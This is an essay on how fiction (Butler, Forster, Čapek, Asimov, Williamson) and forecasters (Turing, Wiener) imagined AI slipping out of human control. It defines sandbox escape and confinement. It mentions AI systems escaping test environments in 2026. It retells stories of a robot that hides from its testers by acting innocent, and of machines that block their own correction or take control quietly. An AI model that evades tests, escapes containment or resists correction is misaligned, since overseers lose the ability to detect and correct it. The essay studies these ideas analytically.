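# Science fiction and academic futurism on AI loss of control and sandbox escape

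## Two traditions of imagining machines out of control

Fiction about machines that turn on their makers is older than the computer. Samuel Butler was writing about the idea in 1863, and novels, plays and films have returned to it ever since. From 1951 onward, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists seriously predicted that people might build machines cleverer than themselves and then fail to control them. Some of these forecasters cited the stories, and some scientists later advised film-makers. Part of the subject stopped being hypothetical in 2026, when AI systems undergoing tests escaped the computing environments meant to contain them.

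The forecasts belong to academic futurism, which is reasoned forecasting about future technology by scientists, philosophers and researchers, published as argument rather than fiction. Academic futurism is wider than the university discipline of futures studies, which grew out of sociology and policy science and was established by the 1960s, according to the World Futures Studies Federation's *About Futures Studies*. Few people who forecast trouble with thinking machines trained in that discipline, but they share its subject, which the federation's *What is Futures Studies?* gives as "possible, probable and preferable futures". Tiberius (2011), in *Path Dependence, Path Breaking, and Path Creation*, adds preventable futures. Most academic futurism about AI running out of control concerns futures that the forecasters want to prevent.

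### Argument and story

A forecaster and a novelist can describe the same machine for different purposes. *Exploring technologies through imaginary worlds* (Mehnert, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) compares science fiction with technology assessment, the practice of studying a technology's consequences early enough to inform decisions about it. Assessors write several plausible scenarios and set them out so that a decision-maker can compare them. A novelist starts from a "what if?" and builds a single world in as much detail as possible, which has to be coherent but need not be likely. The paper quotes the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, who said of fiction writers in 1976 that prediction was "none of their business", and that anyone who wanted to know about the twenty-first century could ask the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its military studies.

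The two kinds of work also fail in different ways. *2001: A Space Odyssey* is no worse as fiction because the year 2001 passed without a murderous ship's computer, but a forecast of one for that year would have been wrong. Warnings are harder to judge. If a forecaster predicts a disaster and people take precautions that prevent it, the forecast has served its purpose but looks mistaken. The outcome is then little evidence of whether the forecast was sound, so a reader has to check whether the premises were true and whether the conclusion followed.

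Science fiction writers have taken part in professional futurism for decades. Ray Bradbury, Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke all contributed to RAND's futurist sessions and to military scenario workshops, as Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert (2026) note in *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*. The paper also counts some technical claims as fiction. It uses the term "sociotechnical fiction" for a statement that is not yet true but that scientists, investors and officials treat as true because it reaches them in a white paper or a research programme rather than a novel. Its leading example is artificial general intelligence, which Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert regard as fictional for lack of consensus and evidence that it is viable. That judgement ages quickly, since every new generation of AI systems changes the evidence. Their point about venue holds up better, because readers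 do give a claim more credit in a technical report than in a paperback, whether or not the argument is stronger.

### What the words mean

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, redirect or stop an AI system. For example, a chain of shops might let a program do its ordering for ten years. If the program then started ordering badly, managers might find that nobody left on the staff knew how to order without it.

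Officials have not agreed on what "loss of control" means. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, called the term "poorly defined to date". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) compares the two main official definitions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If the shops found they could not switch the program off, that would be a loss of control under the European definition, but not under the report's definition as long as somebody could see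 a way to regain control, however slow.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, deals with this by grading events according to how much harm they do and how hard the consequences are to interrupt. In its scheme, summarised in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), an event that does little harm and is easily interrupted counts as "deviation". Severe harm that people can still halt is "bounded" loss of control, and severe harm that persists is "strict" loss of control.

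The same 2026 assessment borrows another distinction from the International AI Safety Report, between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust them or because competitors are doing it. In active loss of control, the systems evade or oppose human oversight. The shops suffered the passive kind. Films mostly show the active kind at its most severe, presumably because gradual dependence is hard to dramatize. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) departs furthest from the films. It ties control to setting and achieving goals, and concludes that people can lose some control to systems far below superhuman ability, and have long been able to. That may well be right, but under so wide a definition loss of control is an ordinary part of modern life, and the term no longer helps much to distinguish one story or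 forecast from another.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. For example, if a company scores its customer-service chatbot on how quickly conversations end, the chatbot may learn to end them before helping the customer. The European code lists misalignment among the possible sources of loss of control, alongside deception, self-replication and several others. Much misalignment never leads to loss of control, because people can still correct it, as the company in this example can by changing the scoring.

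*Confinement*, which researchers also call containment or "boxing", means keeping an AI system cut off from the outside world except through limited, supervised channels. A prison applies the same idea when it lets inmates send letters but reads each one first.

A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment for running or testing software or an AI model. A web browser, for example, runs each page in a sandbox so that a malicious page cannot read the documents on the same computer. In a *sandbox escape*, an AI system or other program reaches networks or machines that its sandbox was meant to block. A malicious page that managed to read those documents would have escaped its sandbox. An escape does not always mean loss of control, because engineers may notice it within minutes and shut the system down. People can also lose control of a system without an escape, as they did with the ordering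 program, which never left the shops' own computers.

Two more terms distinguish machines by motive. A *hostile machine* harms people because it hates, fears or resents them, as in many films. An *indifferent machine* harms people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. A guard dog that hates the postman is hostile, while a combine harvester that runs over a nest of young hares is indifferent. The victim is harmed either way, so the distinction matters mainly for prevention. Kind treatment might placate a machine that resents its makers, but it would have no effect on an indifferent one.

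### Four questions

Novels, films, philosophical essays and engineering papers differ widely in form, so it helps to ask the same questions of each: why the machine acts against its makers, what contains it, how it escapes, and who notices.

Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) is an example, although its creature is flesh and not machinery. People reject the creature for its looks, and the injury drives it to rage and murder. There is hardly an escape to describe, because nothing confines the creature. Victor Frankenstein runs from the room and it leaves. For a long time only Victor knows about it, and he keeps quiet. A technical paper on confinement would instead spend many pages on barriers and the ways past them, and perhaps a sentence on motive. Readers can learn nothing about confinement from a work that never mentions what should have held the machine, however frightening the work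 is.

### Showing that one work influenced another

A forecast can resemble a story without being derived from it, because two people can reach the same idea independently or draw on a common source. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, but both had read Thomas Malthus on population. A novelist and a mathematician could describe the same rebellious machine for either reason. Anyone who imagines a clever prisoner and a fallible guard will soon think of the prisoner persuading the guard to release him, without having read it anywhere. The novelist and the mathematician may also share sources. The scholar Jennifer Rhee, whose work Mehnert and colleagues discuss, finds echoes of the history of slavery in robot stories, and mathematicians know that history too. Editors who trace how scribes copied old manuscripts look for shared mistakes, because two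 scribes seldom make the same odd slip independently. Similarly, a peculiar detail that appears in both a story and a forecast is stronger evidence of borrowing than a similar plot.

Six kinds of evidence show influence better than resemblance does, though each has a weakness. The plainest is a citation. When the mathematician I. J. Good remarked in 1965 that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously, he at least showed that he knew some. But authors also cite stories just to make their writing livelier. Jordan (2018), in *Investigating the Intersection of Science Fiction, Human-Computer Interaction and Computer Science Research*, found that the evidence of fiction's influence on computing was mostly anecdotal. He therefore took 1,400 computing publications that contain the words "science fiction" and recorded the purpose of each reference, which would help to separate decorative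 references from substantive ones. Mulkay, in *Frankenstein and the Debate Over Embryo Research*, had earlier searched the press and the parliamentary record for science-fiction images in Britain's embryo research debate of the 1980s. He found that such images were part of the debate, and that people could rework even the negative ones for their own purposes.

An adviser's credit shows that a scientist had contact with a production, but not how much of the advice reached the screen. The film *Threshold* (1981), about a surgeon who implants an artificial heart, lists eleven doctors as science consultants. The work of one of them, Robert Jarvik, did reach the screen. He modelled the film's heart on his own Jarvik-7, which surgeons implanted in a living patient in December 1982, as the film scholar David Kirby (2010) recounts in *The Future Is Now*.

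Sometimes the film-maker and the entrepreneur are the same person. Brett Leonard directed *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a film about virtual reality, and afterwards raised venture capital for a company to develop interactive entertainment. In such cases, a historian doesn't have to prove that the film-maker knew of the entrepreneur's ideas, but still has to show that the two jobs affected each other.

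Testimony is the most quotable evidence and needs the most care. Martin Cooper, the inventor of the mobile phone, said of Captain Kirk's communicator in *Star Trek* that "to me that was an objective". But he said this in a 2005 programme, some thirty years after the first handheld mobile phone. By then the comparison had become a good story, and its appeal may have influenced his account.

Public opinion surveys can show whether people who have watched films about rebellious machines worry more about AI, but they cannot easily establish whether the films or the worry came first, since people who already worry may choose such films.

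Training data are the newest kind of evidence. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents, which can include stories about AI. Unlike historians of literature, researchers can test the stories' influence by training one model with them and another without them, then comparing how the two behave.

### Imaginaries and prototypes

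Influence can also work through institutions, without a single identifiable author or reader. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relations between science, technology and political power, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" with Sang-Hyun Kim in 2009 for the shared pictures of the future that guide a nation's science and technology. Their *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2015) extended the term to companies, social movements and professional societies. Jasanoff defines these imaginaries as visions of desirable futures that are "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed", meaning that many people share them, organisations plan by them, and leaders act them out in speeches and projects. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, governments use imagined futures to justify spending on research,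 and the resulting advances strengthen their claim to be acting for the public good.

Jasanoff calls science fiction "a repository of sociotechnical imaginaries" in a passage quoted in *Science Fiction, Technology, Technoscience, Innovation* (2022), a blog's collection of quotations. The Harvard programme's *Methodological Pointers* gives *Frankenstein* as the best-known example of a story that became part of the shared culture. It became the emblem of technology out of control, and two centuries later critics of genetically modified crops could coin "Frankenfoods" and expect people to understand.

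The concept fits runaway machines a little awkwardly because its definition refers to desirable futures, though Jasanoff does allow for dystopian fiction as a guide to the harms a society most wants to avoid. A more serious difficulty is explaining how an idea from a novel reaches a government ministry. Matthew Paskins, who reviewed the 2015 book for the British Society for Literature and Science, or BSLS (2017), found it "strikingly uninterested" in how culture carries these visions, including through films and newspapers. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025) reviewed 306 articles that use the concept and still listed the media through which imaginaries travel as a subject for further work.

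Kirby finds one such route in how films get made. A "diegetic prototype" is a technology that exists only in the world of a film (the diegesis), where it works and the characters take it for granted. The film thereby persuades its audience that the technology is needed, workable and benign. For *Minority Report*, the engineer John Underkoffler invented a complete language of hand gestures for controlling a computer, although only a fraction of it appears on screen. He also suggested including a flaw, so when the hero reaches out to shake someone's hand, all his data slides into a corner of the display. Investors and companies asked whether the system was real and offered to fund it if it was not, and Underkoffler founded a firm that won a contract with the defence company Raytheon. Much of this account rests on interviews with people who had benefited from the films and had reason to credit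 them, but the firm and the contract are matters of record.

A film about a machine that kills its crew does not show that the machine is benign, but Kirby has a separate category for bleak films that scientists support as warnings. In a piece published by the Walker Art Center, he compares them to the Ghost of Christmas Future in Dickens, who shows Scrooge a fate he can still avoid. His examples are environmental disasters, but the description suits AI films at least as well. One film can also fit both categories. In *The Lawnmower Man*, a character uses virtual reality to try to take over all the world's computers. These horror scenes angered people who were promoting the technology, but by Kirby's account the film still left audiences wanting to try virtual reality.

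## 1863 to 1950: fiction before the computer

Samuel Butler, a young Englishman, read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* while living in New Zealand and soon began writing about it for the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. His first piece, in 1862, was an anonymous dialogue for and against the theory, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. On 13 June 1863 the paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". In it, Butler applied Darwin's theory to machinery and concluded that people were building their own successors.

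### Butler's argument

Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever. People act as natural selection by continuing to make the machines that serve them and letting the others die out. Watches, for example, descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. He writes that machines are developing in "gigantic strides" while animals and plants barely change. Engineers are also making machines more self-regulating, and Butler expects this self-regulation to do for them what intellect did for people.

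The rest of Butler's argument concerns dependence. Machines cannot reproduce, so they need people to build, fuel and repair them. Butler thinks this need will make them kind masters, and that people will become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He adds that every day more people spend their lives tending machines. He ends by demanding "war to the death" against every machine, and argues that if people cannot destroy their machines, they are already slaves. This last step is weak because people can depend on something without being governed by it, as a city depends on its water pipes.

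In his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), set in an undiscovered country, Butler expanded the letter into a treatise by a local professor. In the chapter *The Book of the Machines*, the professor answers the objection that machines are not conscious. He says the earth was once a hot ball with no consciousness on it, so the lack of consciousness in machines today does not guarantee that they will never have it. He grants that existing machines are not dangerous, but he fears "the extraordinary rapidity with which they are becoming something very different" and wants to stop their progress while people still can. He would not rely on human moral influence to rule them, because he doubts it will ever be safe to trust a machine's moral sense very far.

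The idea of a takeover without a revolt comes from the professor's opponents, whom he quotes in a later chapter, *The Machines*. They expect bondage to arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", and they don't mind, because most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money. The professor finds this dishonourable, but he too expects machines to supersede people gradually. He adds that delay makes the remedy more painful, because suddenly taking away steam power would be like doubling the population without adding food.

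His treatise persuades the country. He asks the Erewhonians to destroy every improvement of the last three hundred years, and they compromise on 271 years. A civil war follows that reportedly kills half the population, and the opponents of machinery win it with the help of newly invented weapons. From then on the law treats anyone who improves a machine as if they had typhus, a grave charge because Erewhon punishes illness as a crime.

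By his own account, Butler was joking. He wrote to Darwin in May 1872 that the theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had first developed it "for mere fun". In the novel he wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make nonsense plausible, and his concealed target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity. He repeated most of this in the preface to the second edition, without naming the target. Reviewers had accused him of mocking Darwin, whom he admired, so he had a motive for playing the chapters down. Still, in the letter of 1863 he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines", which suggests that he was not frightened.

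Butler came to take one part of the machine debate in *Erewhon* seriously. A second Erewhonian writer answers the professor that machines are only extra limbs, as a spade lengthens the arm of the man who digs with it. In the preface to the revised edition, Butler recalled that this reassuring view came from another article he wrote for the *Press*, and that it led him to a theory of life he believed to be "quite sound". He disowned the professor's alarming argument, but his intentions do not settle whether it is any good, and Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener would both cite him in earnest.

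The preface to the second edition also describes a resemblance that did not come from borrowing. The public attributed *Erewhon*'s success to Edward Bulwer-Lytton's novel *The Coming Race* (1871). Butler answered that he had nearly finished his own book before he saw the first advertisement for the other, and had delivered it to a publisher on 1 May 1871. When he later read *The Coming Race*, the number of small similarities surprised him.

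### Frankenstein, Forster and Čapek

Butler thought people would be safe as long as machines needed human help to reproduce. Mary Shelley had already written about the fear that a created being might reproduce in *Frankenstein* (1818). Most of the novel is about a wronged creature's revenge on its maker, Victor Frankenstein, but one episode raises a wider danger. The creature asks Victor for a mate and promises to leave with her for South America. Victor has almost finished making her when he imagines the pair breeding a race that would threaten everyone on earth, and he tears her to pieces.

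E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909) is about dependence on machines. People live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. The Machine has no aims of its own and never rebels. It wears out, and by then nobody alive understands the whole of it. The engineers who did have died, and although they left full instructions, each of their successors has mastered only a part. In a 1944 essay, Forster named Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* as a book that had influenced him, though he described *The Machine Stops* as a reaction to one of H. G. Wells's utopias.

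Forster is most original in explaining why nobody notices the decline. The music develops gasping sighs, the bath water begins to stink and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People send complaints to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, which promises to forward them, but they gradually get used to each fault and stop complaining. Having accepted bad water as normal, they judge the next failure by a lower standard. When the beds stop appearing, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending, and its frankness calms everybody. A man called Kuno saw the signs much earlier, but his mother, Vashti, laughed when he told her.

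The literary scholar Emelie Jonsson argues that Forster's narrator misreads his own story. The narrator blames people for adapting to the Machine, but in Jonsson's reading they die because they have adapted to "a narrow and unreliable niche" and cannot adapt again when it changes. Her reading is more useful for thinking about loss of control because it doesn't treat relying on a machine as a mistake in itself. The danger depends instead on how reliable the system is and whether people have kept any alternative.

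Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, published in 1920, depicts a robot revolt and introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek credited his brother Josef with suggesting the word. The play's robots are made of artificial flesh, mixed in vats on a remote island. They cost 120 dollars each, and one does the work of two and a half people. Factories that don't buy them go bankrupt, and governments buy them as soldiers. Dr Gall, the head of research, secretly changes the "irritability" of some robots because Helena, the director's wife, has begged him for years to give them souls. One of these robots, Radius, tells her that he wants to be "the master of people". A union of robots soon calls on robots to exterminate mankind and then return promptly to work.

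The robot Radius is plainly hostile, but the characters disagree about what made the robots hostile. Gall blames his own alterations to them and the European governments that taught them to fight. Alquist, the builder, blames science, technology and everyone in the room. Stopping production would have been hard anyway. When Helena asks whether anyone is urging the company to do so, Gall answers that the public would lynch anyone who did.

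The managers notice the danger but then talk themselves out of it. Domin, the director, orders a gunboat six months ahead, and a week without post worries all of them. When the mail boat appears exactly on time, they drink to punctuality, taking the working timetable as proof that human order has returned. But the robots, who are also punctual, have taken the boat. Domin's remaining safeguard is the manuscript that explains how to make robots. He planned to sail away with it and dictate terms once production had stopped for a month, but Helena has burned it that morning, hoping to end the making of robots. The robots kill everyone except Alquist and then find that they cannot replace themselves as they wear out. The English version by Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair closes with two humanised robots as a new Adam and Eve.

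### Asimov's rules

By the late 1930s American magazines had printed so many stories about robots turning on their inventors that Isaac Asimov, then a chemistry student in New York, was tired of them. Eando Binder wrote against the pattern before Asimov did. In Binder's "I, Robot" (1939), people wrongly accuse a gentle robot of murdering its maker, and the robot understands their fear only after finding a copy of *Frankenstein*. Asimov began his first robot story a few months after Binder's appeared, and acknowledged that it had influenced him.

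Isaac Asimov called the fear that a creation will turn on its maker the "Frankenstein complex". In his introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964), he complained that stories built on this fear treat knowledge as a sin that brings its own punishment. He pointed out that knives have hilts and electric wires have insulation, and said engineers would build safeguards into robots as well. His own safeguard was the Three Laws of Robotics, which he worked out with his editor, John W. Campbell, in 1940. Each later credited the other. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law, and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the First or Second.

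In Asimov's stories, each of these laws acts on a robot's brain as a pressure that varies with the circumstances, rather than as a rule the robot consults. The plot of "Runaround" (1942) depends on this. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun, and they send a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool. Hours later they find him running in circles around the pool, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan as if drunk.

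Powell works out why. Donovan gave the order casually, without mentioning that their lives depended on it, so the pressure to obey is weak. Speedy was expensive, so the manufacturer strengthened his Third Law, and something near the pool could destroy him. The pressure to obey is the same everywhere, but the pressure to keep away grows as he gets closer to the danger, so at some distance the two are equal. Speedy retreats when he is closer than that and advances when he is farther away. Nothing opposes sideways movement, so he keeps circling.

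The engineers throw down chemicals that make the area more dangerous to Speedy. By the same reasoning, this raises *D* at every distance, so he only settles into a different orbit. They need a pressure that can overwhelm both of the others, so Powell walks out into the deadly sunlight, and the First Law brings Speedy running to save him. They then send Speedy to another pool with a much more emphatic order, and he comes straight back with the selenium.

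Speedy means no harm, and each of his rules is sensible on its own. The fault comes from how the strengths of the rules combine in a situation the designers did not foresee. The engineers can diagnose it because they know the design, an advantage nobody in Forster's story has.

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), scientists at a secret base in space work near radiation that is harmless to them in small doses but destroys the brains of robots, which keep rushing in to rescue them. The government therefore orders a few robots whose First Law lacks the clause about inaction, so they may not harm a person but need not prevent harm. An exasperated physicist tells one of them to go and lose itself. It obeys by hiding among sixty-two unmodified robots of the same model in a ship's cargo, and all sixty-three deny being the modified one.

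The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains why the missing clause matters. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, because letting go would not count as harming him if the robot knew it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the robot's rules would not require it to catch the weight.

The robot she wants is hard to identify because it recognises a test and responds as an innocent robot would. When she drops a weight towards a volunteer, all sixty-three robots jump up to save him. She repeats the test after telling them that electric cables will kill any robot that moves, expecting only the modified one to stay seated. None of them moves, because the lost robot has already persuaded the others that a robot that dies on the way cannot save anyone.

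Calvin then tests for knowledge instead of the missing clause. She tells the robots that deadly gamma rays lie between them and the man, but she uses harmless infrared. Only the modified robot has learned at the base to tell the two apart. It sees no danger, assumes the others see none either, and jumps up to blend in with them, but it is the only one to move. When she confronts it, it attacks her, and her colleagues destroy it with real gamma rays.

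In this story, Calvin's colleague Peter Bogert uses the phrase "Frankenstein complex" to dismiss her alarm about the modified robots, and she turns out to be right. So Asimov's fiction is less reassuring than his essay. Unlike a knife's hilt, which works the same way whoever holds it, his laws depend on what a robot knows and how it reasons, as later critics pointed out at length. "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) goes further. The computers that run the world economy quietly arrange for their opponents to lose influence, since an economy without the computers would do people more harm. Calvin concludes that mankind no longer decides its own future, and she approves. Machines that still obey the First Law have gained control without a revolt, much as Butler's complacent Erewhonians expected.

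### Williamson's humanoids

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared in the same magazine as "Little Lost Robot", a few months later and under the same editor. Its black, polite humanoids come from the distant planet Wing IV, and their single Prime Directive is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. The duty to guard corresponds to the clause that Asimov's scientists had removed, which made their lost robot dangerous. Williamson's humanoids are dangerous because nothing limits this duty.

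Underhill, who sells an inferior make of robot, watches the humanoids take over his town. They do all the work free of charge, but they forbid driving because cars crash, and they keep people away from sharp tools. His daughter gives up the violin because the humanoids play better than she ever could. They also treat unhappiness as harm and cure it with brain surgery. Each step follows from the directive, and at first people sign the agreements willingly. Because the humanoids feel no hatred, they are closer to the indifferent machine than to the hostile one, though "indifferent" is an imperfect description of machines that attend only to human welfare.

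The humanoids' inventor, Sledge, explains how people lost the power to correct them. His earlier discoveries had produced terrible weapons and a war that devastated Wing IV, and he built the humanoids to prevent another. He feared that somebody would turn them into soldiers, so he protected their central brain, which directs them all, against any human tampering. That protection also keeps him out, and he fails when he tries to destroy the brain from a distance. The humanoids then operate on him, and he wakes up content, believing that he only imagined inventing them. To avoid the same operation, Underhill hastily assures them that he is perfectly happy, a pretense like that of the robot in "Little Lost Robot", which acts normal so that people will not find it.

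Williamson later connected the story with the atomic bomb and the discovery that well-meant inventions could end in disaster. That would explain why its inventor, Sledge, means well, unlike the proud Victor Frankenstein or Čapek's greedy shareholders. Sledge has thought hard about misuse. His mistake is to assume his one instruction is right and to make sure nobody can ever change it.

### People behind the walls

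Hardly anyone in these works tries to isolate a thinking machine, so escapes are rare. Butler considers destroying machines and submitting to them, but never locking them up. The closest thing to confinement in *Erewhon* is a museum of old machines, most of them broken. The factory in *R.U.R.* stands on an island that might have served as a prison, but the company ships out fifteen thousand robots a day. Asimov puts his safeguards inside the robot's brain. His lost robot comes closest to an escape when it hides in a ship at a secret base, but it is obeying an order to get lost and shows no particular wish to leave.

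Where these stories have walls, the people are usually inside them. The managers in *R.U.R.* electrify their garden fence to keep the robots out, using current from a power station they might lose. Forster's Machine uses the tentacles of its repair equipment to drag Kuno back from the surface. The doors of Underhill's rebuilt house have no knobs, and only the humanoids can open them.

The likely reason is that these writers imagined machines as workers. A robot that sweeps streets or fetches selenium has to go where the work is, and would be useless if locked away. Confinement is practical only for a machine that can be useful by answering questions, and before 1950 few writers had much reason to imagine one.

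## 1951 to 1965: Turing, Wiener and Good cite the stories

By 1951 several electronic computers were running, so scientists could think about a real machine, one that stayed in a room and answered questions. Over the next fourteen years, three mathematicians who knew computers well, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, predicted that people might lose control of later ones. Turing and Wiener named Samuel Butler in their predictions, and Good mentioned a science fiction story without giving its title. The three forecasts were not independent, since Good had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking and, in a 1958 lecture, repeated something Wiener had told him.

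A novelist can simply say that the machines have taken over, but a forecaster who borrows the idea ought to add something, such as a mechanism, a reason to expect it, or a date.

### Turing on the BBC

Turing gave two radio talks on the subject in or around 1951. He wrote one for *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme from Manchester in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued against the common belief that you cannot make a machine think for you. His machine would start out simple and learn by experience. It would keep an indexed memory of its experiences, so that when it faced a choice it could look up similar situations and check how its earlier decisions had turned out. Turing also proposed giving its teacher two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain.

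Supposing that such machines were possible, Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could converse with one another to sharpen their wits. He concluded that at some stage people should expect them "to take control, in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

Turing introduces a new mechanism, in which machines improve through their own experience and not, as in Butler, only because people keep building better ones. He thinks they would get ahead of people because a machine could keep adding to what it knew, while a human expert dies and the next one starts again from school.

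Turing gives no argument for the last step. Being clever doesn't necessarily give people power, and the cleverest people in a country seldom govern it. He refers listeners to the novel *Erewhon* instead of explaining how the machines would turn cleverness into power. The novel doesn't settle this, because it contains more than one route to machine rule, including a gradual surrender by people who enjoy the comforts machines provide.

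The other talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, was broadcast on 15 May 1951. Turing mainly wanted to defend describing computers as brains, and he argued that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. People might keep it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but even then "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might one day overtake humanity, which he said worries nobody because it seems millions of years away. He thought the danger from machines was closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

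Turing gave a date, but it was too loose for anyone alive in 1951 to prove him wrong. He mentioned the off switch only to say that people's pride would still be hurt, and he left open whether it would work.

Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers in *The Essential Turing* (2004), called the vision of machines taking control "now hackneyed" and added, "No doubt this is comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot, writing in 2015, described Turing's response to fears about AI as "gentle mockery" with "a serious edge". A more recent interpretation is that Turing was writing pointed satire, aimed less at the human race than at intellectuals who guarded their own authority. On this view, he hoped machines would make their supposedly superior work routine and so spread power more widely.

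The text supports the satirical reading. In the Manchester talk, Turing predicts great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs, then teases them that they would have plenty to do in trying to understand what the machines were saying. But he had made versions of the argument every year since 1947, which suggests it was more than a passing joke. Copeland's phrase was a judgment of the idea, not of Turing's tone, and it has become less convincing since 2004. Satire can still contain a sincere forecast, whether or not the forecast is right. Butler, by his own account, had been joking too, so one of the first forecasts by a computer scientist that machines would rule may be a half-serious remark that cites a comic novel.

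### Wiener on speed

Wiener took Butler seriously. A professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In December 1959 he lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and the association's journal *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). In it he complained that people had "pooh-poohed" the danger and flatly contradicted Butler's prediction. They believed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course.

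Wiener replied that Butler's critics were thinking of Victorian machines, which supplied only power, while the new machines could do some thinking and communicating. His best evidence was a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that played checkers (draughts). The program scored each legal move by adding up several features of the resulting position, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, with a weight for each. After a run of games, it reviewed the record and changed the weights to favour whatever had tended to lead to wins. In a later book, Wiener gave an example in which three weights changed from 9, 4 and 4 to 10, 3 and 2. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, the program could beat Samuel.

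Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This claims too much, because Samuel could still stop or rewrite the program even though he could not foresee its moves. He also learned to beat it again after some instruction and practice, as Wiener reported in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964). The program does refute the belief that Wiener set out to attack, since it did things that Samuel, who had written every line of it, had not put there and could not at first counter.

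Wiener's central argument is that people may lose control of a machine because it works faster than they do, even if it is no cleverer. He grants that people can probably understand any machine eventually, but they may not understand it in time to prevent harm. Control depends on feedback, which requires somebody to see what is happening, compare it with what they want and make a correction. The power to correct is useless if the information arrives after the damage. A driver in a fast car may hit a wall before he can react, even though his brakes work. Wiener compares the problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but he cannot stand because his brain does not receive information about their position.

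Wiener treats the off switch better than Turing does, because he recognizes that a switch helps only someone who knows when to use it. With a fast machine, he writes, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Wiener's business example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. To use invented figures, suppose the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and customers buy 60,000. The factory adds 40,000 unsold bottles a day, so after 180 days the owner has 7.2 million. If the machinery doubled its output while sales stayed the same, he would have that many in just over seven weeks.

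This failure required two faults. The owner wanted profit but asked for bottles, which brought profit only while they were selling, and he didn't check his stock. If he had checked it every Friday, he would have caught the problem despite the badly chosen goal. If he had asked for profit, he could have safely checked less often.

Wiener thought it likely that somebody would use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine needs many examples to learn from, and humanity would probably be gone before real nuclear wars had supplied enough. Its programmers would therefore have to train it on a simulated war with rules for scoring. If the rules awarded points for destroying enemy bases and none for keeping one's own cities, a machine that learned to score well might choose a war that left both countries in ruins, and by its rules it would have won. Wiener calls this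 "a nominal victory on points" that sacrifices everything the country cares about. Because nobody dies in a simulation, the programmers could run it for years without noticing the omission, and discover it only in a real war, when it was too late to correct.

In both cases the machine works exactly as its makers built it to, and has no malice. Wiener therefore describes how disaster could happen without angry robots like Čapek's or a contest for mastery. He declines to give a date, but he passes on his friends' estimate that computers would play master-level chess within ten to twenty-five years, and says that he is no chess expert.

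Wiener's direct argument for Butler's prediction is weaker than his bottle factory example. He says that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Clever Greek slaves, he argues, must often have managed their duller Roman masters, and as machines operate at a higher level, the catastrophe that Butler foresaw "comes nearer and nearer". But a Greek slave had desires of his own before anyone enslaved him, and Wiener does not say where a machine would get any. The bottle factory example is more convincing because it requires only the owner's desire, which the owner has expressed badly.

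### Wishes that come true

Wiener used tales of magic to explain how a machine can ruin its owner by obeying him. An American magazine had already published Jack Williamson's story about humanoids that do something similar, but Wiener chose stories that readers of *Science* would have known since childhood.

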